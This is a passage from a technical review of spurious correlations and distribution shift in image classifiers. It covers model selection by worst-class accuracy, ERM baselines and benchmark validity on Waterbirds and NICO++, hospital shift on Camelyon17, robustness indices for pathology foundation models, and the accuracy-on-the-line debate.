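Even methods that train without group labels usually need them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average validation accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (ERM), averaged over four datasets, fell by 15.6 points to 57.9%. Just Train Twice fell by 19.7 points to 54.4%, below ERM. Cutting all groups to equal size lost the least, 10.4 points, and had the highest accuracy, 68.4%, though it still used group labels in training.

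Yang and colleagues looked for a better criterion for choosing when to stop training. For each run, they used each criterion to pick a stopping point from the validation data. They then compared its worst-group test accuracy with that of an oracle, which picks the best stopping point using the test results. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

| Criterion on the validation data | Six selected datasets | All 12 datasets |
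|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Highest AUC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest average accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy needs only class labels and was the best of the 14 criteria on ten of the 12 datasets. However, the contrast between 1.8 and 15.0 points is larger than usual. On the six datasets outside the selection, the loss was 2.9 points with worst-class accuracy and 5.3 with average accuracy.

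CelebA shows why choosing networks by worst-class accuracy works. With the training proportions, blond men are 0.9% of all people but 5.7% of blond people. If a network's accuracy on blond men falls by 40 points, its average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, while its accuracy on the blond class falls by 2.3. The criterion also rules out networks that fail on the rare class altogether. It doesn't detect errors on a group too small to noticeably affect its class's accuracy, and using it on CelebA still resulted in a loss of 5.0 points.

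Other work has since used the criterion. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy for comparisons without group labels. Garg and colleagues stop adding stages when worst-group accuracy, measured on groups their model infers, falls significantly below its best value so far.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept their validation data as skewed as their training data and found that the shortage of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable. They argue that earlier papers overestimated how robust their methods would be in practice because those papers used validation sets with plenty of minority examples.

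Of the five methods compared, counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It generates slightly altered images that change the network's prediction and adds them to the training data. It was also the only method that did not need group labels. The result needs independent confirmation, because Bender helped develop the method and the study applied group DRO to an already trained network instead of using it from the start.

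### The spread of ERM baselines on Waterbirds

A method's gain over ERM depends heavily on how good the ERM baseline is. On Waterbirds, most papers report worst-group accuracy for ERM between about 32% and 75%, and careful tuning has raised it above 85%.

| Source | Starting weights | Choice of settings | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Random | Class-balanced accuracy on data like the training set | 32.2% |
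| Kumar | ImageNet | One run, trained to convergence | 57.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | ImageNet | Best of 16 combinations | 69.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ImageNet | Best of 50 combinations and 360 epochs, by worst-group accuracy | 85.5% |

Other figures fall in between. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%, and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9%. The 2025 paper also tested ERM on a version of the dataset in which the background always matches the bird in training, and ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 46.4%.

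Pretraining accounts for much of the spread in results. Yang and colleagues trained one type of vision transformer from several sets of pretrained weights, without group labels. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 26.5% with OpenAI's CLIP weights and 82.7% with weights from SWAG, a collection of 3.6 billion Instagram photos labelled by their hashtags. DFR raised these figures to 77.4% and 88.6%, narrowing the gap from 56 points to 11.

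The low CLIP figure may also depend on how the team adapted the network. Zaazou and Thomas got 72.6% from CLIP with ERM by training the last layer first and then the whole network.

Yang and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining can't explain the 16-point gap between their results. Their hyperparameter searches differed, however. Idrissi and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights and included very small batches and learning rates. For ERM, Yang and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, and they tried a narrower range of batch sizes. Chance also matters, because ERM's standard deviation over the three seeds in SubpopBench was 4.7 points.

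The same method can show a large or small gain over ERM depending on the evaluation. Just Train Twice beat ERM on Waterbirds by 14.1 points in the paper that introduced it, but by only 2.1 points in SubpopBench's evaluation without group labels.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Benchmarks also disagree about which methods are best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark:

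1. **ERM failure.** An ERM network's accuracy should differ between groups. The measure is the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with others.

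The third test needs a measure of how similar two problems are. Bell and colleagues train one network by ERM and another with each example weighted by one divided by the size of its group. They then calculate the Bayes factor

K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted network) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ERM network) ]

A high K means that training that discourages use of the spurious feature makes the correct labels much more probable. The published values are so small that they must be averages per example. On that reading, K = 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted network typically assigned the correct label 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network did.

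Unlike a plain correlation between attribute and label, K depends on how easily the network can learn each feature. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K, and adding noise to the birds raised it, although the correlation stayed the same.

The last column of the table measures convergent validity, based on the correlation between the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks. The value is higher when this correlation declines more steeply as the difference in K between the benchmarks grows.

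| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
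| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The team made Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants to check their tests. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. In Animals vs. Plants, the attribute is whether a photo comes from Asia or Europe, which a linear classifier could not predict better than chance.

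ImageNetBG fails all three tests. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Animals vs. Plants should fail the third test, because a network can hardly exploit an attribute it can't detect.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker. Bell and colleagues warn against comparing K between image networks and language networks, but they compared MultiNLI mostly with image benchmarks. Waterbirds and Citybirds also have high values partly because they are nearly copies of each other, which gives each a partner with the same K. The paper sets no numerical thresholds, though Animals vs. Plants passes the second test at 2.96 and ImageNetBG fails it at 2.16.

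Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset either by averaging scores over valid benchmarks only or by taking the best method from the benchmark whose K is closest to the new dataset's. Restricting the average to valid benchmarks changes the top method from group DRO to balanced sampling. Balanced sampling beat group DRO on six of nine test datasets, but its average lead was only 0.7 points.

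Choosing a method based on the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. Its average was still 0.5 points below that of balanced sampling, mainly because it led to a poor choice of method for MetaShift. These results are too close to support a firm rule. CRT, group DRO, balanced sampling and reweighting by group size all had high and fairly stable accuracy across the benchmarks.

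### The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++

In the SubpopBench results with group labels, DFR ranks first on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, and second to last on NICO++, with 23.7%.

NICO++ has 60 object classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Class and context are only weakly related, and some combinations never appear in training. K is −0.47, so reweighting the groups worsens predictions for the worst group.

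DFR also has little data on NICO++. The new last layer has about 120,000 weights, and the validation set has at most 25 images per group. Some groups have fewer, so cutting every group to the size of the smallest discards even more. DFR's average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM, which is consistent with the last layer having too few examples. When DFR balanced only the classes, without group labels, it had the best worst-group accuracy of all methods on NICO++, 38.0%.

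The scores on NICO++ are very noisy as well. Several methods scored exactly 33.3% or 40.0% in all three runs. Each test group was meant to have 50 images, but a group of 50 can't produce a score of 33.3%, so the worst groups must be smaller. The two scores may differ by a single image. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, the best method scored 37.78%, the average of 33.3%, 40% and 40%. Balanced sampling scored 35.56%, the average of 33.3%, 33.3% and 40%.

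Across the 19 methods with published scores on both Waterbirds and NICO++, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.15. Excluding DFR changes it to about +0.18. This change of sign is a good reason to doubt that DFR suits a dataset with hundreds of small groups, but the negative correlation is only weak evidence that the two benchmarks rank methods in opposite orders.

### Worst-group accuracy and precision

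Worst-group accuracy does not directly measure precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the worst class and less well-calibrated predicted probabilities. They call this a fundamental trade-off, though their results with group labels show it clearly on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

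| | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision of any class |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| CelebA, DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% |

On CelebA, DFR differed from ERM largely in that it labelled more people blond. According to the published figures, it correctly labelled about 95% of blond people, compared with 91% for ERM, but it also labelled about 8.5% of non-blond people blond, up from 4.3%. Because non-blond people are more than six times as numerous, this lowers precision considerably.

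On Waterbirds, the background leads ERM to miss waterbirds on land and mistake landbirds on water for waterbirds. DFR raised the share of waterbirds recognised from about 81% to 92% and reduced the share of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds from about 15% to 7.5%. Merely favouring waterbirds, the rarer class, would have improved the first figure but worsened the second, so the gains on both suggest that DFR uses better evidence.

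In medicine, a classifier that favours diagnosing a rare disease may reach high worst-group accuracy and still lead to further tests for many healthy people.

### Changes inside the minority group

All these comparisons test on the minority group as the benchmark defines it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also changes what the minority group contains, for example by altering the mix of bird species in Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy with these changes.

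The effect was larger on CelebA. PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's method on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the minority group changed. The paper's method, which is designed for changes within groups as well as between them, lost less accuracy.

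## Camelyon17 and the shift to an unseen hospital

In Camelyon17, the test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, so the network is tested on a new group rather than a new mixture of groups it has already seen. Both the results and the remedies that help look quite different from those on Waterbirds.

### The task and the split by hospital

Breast cancer often spreads first to nearby lymph nodes. To look for it, pathologists cut a node into thin slices, stain them and scan the slides. The classifier predicts whether the centre of a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a slide contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals.

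Koh and colleagues included the task in WILDS, using ten slides from each of five hospitals. Three hospitals provide the training data, a fourth provides the data for choosing settings, and the fifth provides the test data.

| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| Validation, known hospitals | the same 3 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation, new hospital | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
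| Test, new hospital | 1 | 10 | 85,054 |

Ten networks trained by ERM, differing only in the random seed, averaged 93.2% accuracy on the known hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital, where guessing would give about 50%. The standard deviation over the seeds was 5.2 points for the known hospitals and 6.4 for the test hospital, so a single training run could easily score 64% or 77% on the test hospital. If a new method beats one ERM run by five points, the difference may be due to the seed.

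The 23-point gap probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. The known-hospital patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so the network has already seen tissue from the same patients. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, cites evidence that this kind of overlap can inflate performance estimates by up to 41%. Koh and colleagues also chose the hospital with the most distinctive-looking slides as the test hospital. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, so one oddly stained slide can noticeably change the result.

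### Stains and scanners as spurious features

The usual stain combines two dyes. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue to purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's procedure, its staining fluids and the scanner. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner, and the other two each used a different one.

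The team also plotted how Phikon-v2, a network pretrained on pathology slides, represents patches from these hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed a single cluster, and those from the other two formed separate clusters. When the team grouped the patches automatically by their representations, the groups matched the hospitals fairly well (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but matched the presence of tumour no better than chance (0.00).

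Such differences can cause a network to make errors in two ways. If one hospital sends mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign, the stain predicts the label, as the hospital did in the pneumonia example. Differences in staining can also cause errors when tumours are equally common everywhere. As an invented example, suppose that a classifier measures the darkness of the nuclei, which is normally distributed with mean +1 for tumour and −1 for healthy tissue and a standard deviation of 1, and answers "tumour" above 0. It is right 84.1% of the time. If a new laboratory stains everything darker by 1, the classifier finds 97.7% of the tumours but correctly labels only 50% of the healthy patches, and its average accuracy falls to 73.9%. Measuring darkness relative to the rest of the slide would have avoided this drop. Mahajan and colleagues' counterexample likewise adds a domain-specific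 quantity to the core one.

### Why reweighting the groups does not help much

Two labels and three training hospitals make six groups. Reweighting changes only the proportions of these groups, so it cannot add the fifth hospital's stain. Worst-group accuracy is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on accuracy at that hospital, and a network could be 95% accurate in all six groups and still fail on the new slides. Yang and colleagues call this shift attribute generalisation, and balancing the data brought no gain on it in their benchmark either.

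The first results on Camelyon17 fit this argument. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, group DRO, with the hospitals as groups, averaged 68.4% accuracy on the test hospital, and invariant risk minimisation averaged 64.2%. Both are below ERM's 70.3%, but the standard deviations across seeds were seven to eight points, so the differences could be due to chance.

The 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues also included Camelyon17, with settings chosen using data from the known hospitals only.

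| Method | Known hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| ERM with balanced classes | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 90.5% | 66.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1% | 65.8% |
| Generative classifier | 98.3% | 90.8% |

Balancing the classes changed nothing, presumably because tumour and healthy patches are already about equally common. Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples that a first network gets wrong, lost 12.5 points on the unseen hospital. Learning from Failure, which uses a deliberately biased network to choose which examples a second network focuses on, lost 12.0. A network's mistakes on Waterbirds can point to birds on the wrong background, but on Camelyon17 they may mostly be ambiguous or badly labelled patches. Emphasising those patches would explain why both methods also did worse on the known hospitals.

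The generative classifier, which models the whole image for each class, had an error rate of 9.2% on the unseen hospital, compared with 21.7% for ERM. The proportional difference was even larger on the known hospitals, where the error rates were 1.7% and 4.8%, so some of the gain may come from better tumour detection in general. Li and colleagues compared many training runs to see whether generative classifiers did better on the new hospital than their accuracy on known hospitals would predict. They thought this was possible for Camelyon17 but found the results too noisy to be sure.

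Other methods have also scored above 90%. A public list of results shows 93.3% on the test hospital for a method by Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), but does not record whether they followed the WILDS rules on training data and model selection. The training data matters because the test is easier for a network that has already trained on slides from many other laboratories than for one trained on slides from three hospitals.

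### Two versions of the robustness index

Most newer work in pathology starts from foundation models pretrained on large collections of slides without labels. One might expect a model that has seen hundreds of laboratories to ignore the stain. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this by looking at which images lie close together in the representation. For each patch they took the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated the robustness index

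R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same hospital)

with both counts added up over all patches. An index above 1 means that biology determines the neighbourhoods more than the hospital does.

The study tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow2's predecessor, Virchow, each scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's representation identified a patch's hospital with 99.3% accuracy and its cancer type with 83%.

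The hospital also affected the mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer. If the representation ignored the hospital, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

On this dataset, even a representation with no information about cancer type or hospital would score about 1. The five cancer types have 500, 500, 400, 300 and 300 patches, and the five hospitals have the same counts in a different order, so neighbours picked at random would match the cancer type as often as the hospital. The index therefore has to be read together with the model's accuracy.

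PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, uses a stricter version with values from 0 to 1. It ignores neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and OS is the number with different biology from the same hospital. Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours, of which 28 match it in both biology and hospital, 2 only in biology, 12 only in hospital and 8 in neither. The first index is 30/40 = 0.75, but the second is 2/14 = 0.14. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, although both are called the robustness index.

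PathoROB has three datasets, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. One consists of lymph-node patches from the five Camelyon hospitals. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, the 20 models tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models pretrained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Kömen and colleagues tried to repair the models by standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations for differences between hospitals, but accuracy still dropped across hospitals, even with both corrections combined.

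### More robust pathology models in 2026

In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv reported a method for further training existing pathology models so that they respond less to stain and scanner. They applied it to ten models, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Model | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after | Three datasets, before | Three datasets, after |
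|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k (afterwards "Mascaret") | 0.478 | 0.907 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Phikon-v2 (afterwards "Phaet") | 0.019 | 0.702 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 | 0.476 | 0.630 |

The gains were largest on Camelyon, where the average over all ten models rose from 0.52 to 0.81. The extra training used no slides from the five Camelyon hospitals, so the models had learned to rely less on stain and scanner differences in general. In Phikon-v2's representation, the automatic grouping had matched the hospitals but now matched the tumours (0.67, against 0.01 for the hospitals). But Phikon itself still scored only 0.244 on Camelyon, so the method doesn't work for every model.

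Ignoring the hospital mostly did not make the models lose useful information. All ten improved on average over 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, and the overall average rose from 54.9 to 56.6 points. Nine of the ten improved at predicting gene activity, and eight improved on a collection of patch-level tasks.

*HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new model trained from the start with robustness in mind. Common tissue patterns dominate a clinical archive, so the team sorted 1.1 billion patches into 10,000 visual clusters and capped the number taken from each, which left 500 million for training. HERO scored 0.836 on Camelyon and 0.892 on average. Its average was higher than those of the six older models in the paper's comparison, the best of which scored 0.861. Mascaret had reached 0.924 two months earlier and scored higher than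 HERO on all three datasets. The paper's comparison can't show that capping the clusters improved the scores, because HERO also differs from the other models in its data and training.

The HERO team also tested the effects of stain and scanner separately, using the same tissue scanned on different devices or stained with different procedures. For each patch, they checked whether the matching patch from the other version was among its ten nearest neighbours. With HERO, it was in 79% of cases when the scanner changed, 42% when the stain changed and 28% when both did. Changing the stain disturbed all seven models more than changing the scanner.

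### Doubts about the index

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that most Camelyon patches don't count towards the PathoROB index. The index uses only each patch's nearest neighbours, 11 in their tests, and counts those that match the patch in biology but not hospital (SO) or in hospital but not biology (OS). The nearest neighbours usually match in both, and the first one that counts came at a median rank of about 149 out of 20,400 patches. Across the 20 models they tested, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, and the contributing patches differed from model to model.

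Their alternative, CRoMa, finds the five nearest neighbours of each kind for every patch and compares their average distances. Each patch gets a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the patches with the same biology from other hospitals are closer on average. On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median score. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median, 0.20, but 12.9% of patches for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH scored zero or below. Across all the models, this share ranged from 9.2% to 99.3%.

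The new measure ranks models almost the same way as the old index does (correlation 0.95). Both rankings are nearly the reverse of ranking models by how accurately one can predict the hospital from their representations. The advantage of the new measure is that a hospital could use it to find out which of its patches are at risk.

Grisi and colleagues used DINOv2, a model for everyday photographs, as a control. Its median robustness score of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models. Pretraining on slides had made those 11 at least as good as DINOv2 at recognising tumours, but also better at recognising laboratories. DINOv2 was the least accurate of all the models at telling tumour from healthy tissue, which confirms that a good robustness score does not make a good pathology model.

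A representation with less information about its source also doesn't always do better on new slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate cancer in nine slides, leaving one slide out of the training data each time. The slide could be identified most accurately from the representation of HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue (90.3%), but HistoEncoder was also the most accurate at grading the left-out slide (59.7%). For Virchow2, both figures were lower, at 81.0% and 47.2%. Nine slides from a single institution are not much evidence, but the result fits the earlier findings on last-layer retraining.

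### Accuracy on the line

If spurious features mattered much in practice, some networks should do better on known data and worse on new data because they rely on those features more. Researchers who compared large numbers of networks mostly found the opposite. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern "accuracy on the line": networks that are more accurate on data like the training set are also more accurate on data from elsewhere. The relation is close to a straight line if one first transforms both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ,

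Φ⁻¹(accuracy on known data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data)

with the same positive a for all networks. Many took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare outside artificial benchmarks, and that the best way to a robust classifier is a more accurate one.

Camelyon17 was an exception from the start. Miller and colleagues themselves listed it among the cases where the correlation was weaker.

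Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), found an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17. They took the ten ERM networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer many times for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. With nearly every network, longer retraining raised accuracy on the known hospitals slightly and lowered it on the unseen one.

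These differences were small, so the team also trained groups of 24 last layers at once, penalizing layers that responded to the same features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range. Accuracy on the known hospitals and the unseen one rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the known hospitals came with losses on the unseen one.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse relation between accuracy on the known hospitals and accuracy on the unseen one. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers retrained for ten epochs, the relation disappeared because differences between seeds hid the trend within each network. The points instead formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy on the known hospitals and widely varying accuracy on the unseen one.

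Choosing a classifier by its accuracy on known hospitals can therefore mean rejecting the one that would perform best at a new hospital. WILDS provides a separate validation hospital for this reason, though a classifier that performs well there may not perform well at the test hospital.

### Misspecified benchmarks

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on the line is better evidence about the benchmarks than about spurious features. They call a benchmark misspecified if a network can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test data. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked showed accuracy on the line.

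Suppose that, in the earlier Gaussian model, the attribute agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples but in only 85% of those from a new hospital. The accuracy of a classifier that adds the spurious feature to the core feature drops from 90.0% to 85.8%, which is still higher than the 84.1% from the core feature alone. Using the spurious feature therefore improves the benchmark score, and the results show accuracy on the line, as long as agreement at the new hospital stays above about 81%.

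Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises the resulting advice, which is to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not to average results over datasets that differ in this respect. By that standard, the weak or inverse relation on Camelyon17 counts in its favour. The case for discarding the other benchmarks is less clear. If a correlation holds up well enough at most new hospitals, a developer may reasonably want to use it, and a benchmark that reflects this measures something real. But such a benchmark can't show how the classifier would perform if the correlation broke down. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) add in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that accuracy on the line is itself fragile, since noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy it.

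### Hidden subsets at two Camelyon17 hospitals

An average can also hide the damage. In the Gaussian example with 85% agreement, the classifier that uses the spurious feature wins overall but does no better than guessing on the 15% of examples where the attribute conflicts with the label. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in real benchmarks without knowing the attribute. Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

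1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the known data, and record which test images each one classifies correctly.
2. Search for a subset of S test images on which the networks' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on known data.
3. Check the correlation on networks that played no part in the search.

The Camelyon17 experiment tested 944 trained networks separately on two held-out hospitals. Across all the images from each hospital, networks that did better on known data also did better on the new data. This relation reversed, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, on a subset of 35,000 of the 129,838 images (about 27%) from the first hospital and 60,000 of the 146,722 images (about 41%) from the second.

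The positive overall relation doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier papers. Salaudeen and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, so the weaker relation that Miller and colleagues saw could still qualify. Salaudeen and colleagues also compared different architectures, whereas Teney and colleagues compared versions of the same network. They used different hospitals from the earlier papers, too. Their image counts match neither the validation nor the test hospital in WILDS, so the hospitals must be two of the three that WILDS uses for training.

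Any search through more than 100,000 images will find some subset with a negative correlation, so the checks matter. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The images that networks misclassified most often generally had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect was not just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. The third step guards against patterns peculiar to the networks used in the search. On chest X-rays, the result held, though less strongly, when the search and the check used entirely different families of networks.

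None of these checks identifies the feature responsible. Medical records gave some clues for the chest X-rays, since certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs were more common in the subset. The Camelyon17 patches come with little information beyond the hospital, and Salaudeen and colleagues could not say what the images in the subsets have in common. The stain is an obvious candidate. Another possibility is that the networks that did best on known hospitals were more likely to label patches from a new hospital as tumour. They would then do worse on its healthy patches and better on its tumour patches, and a search like this would pick out the healthy ones.
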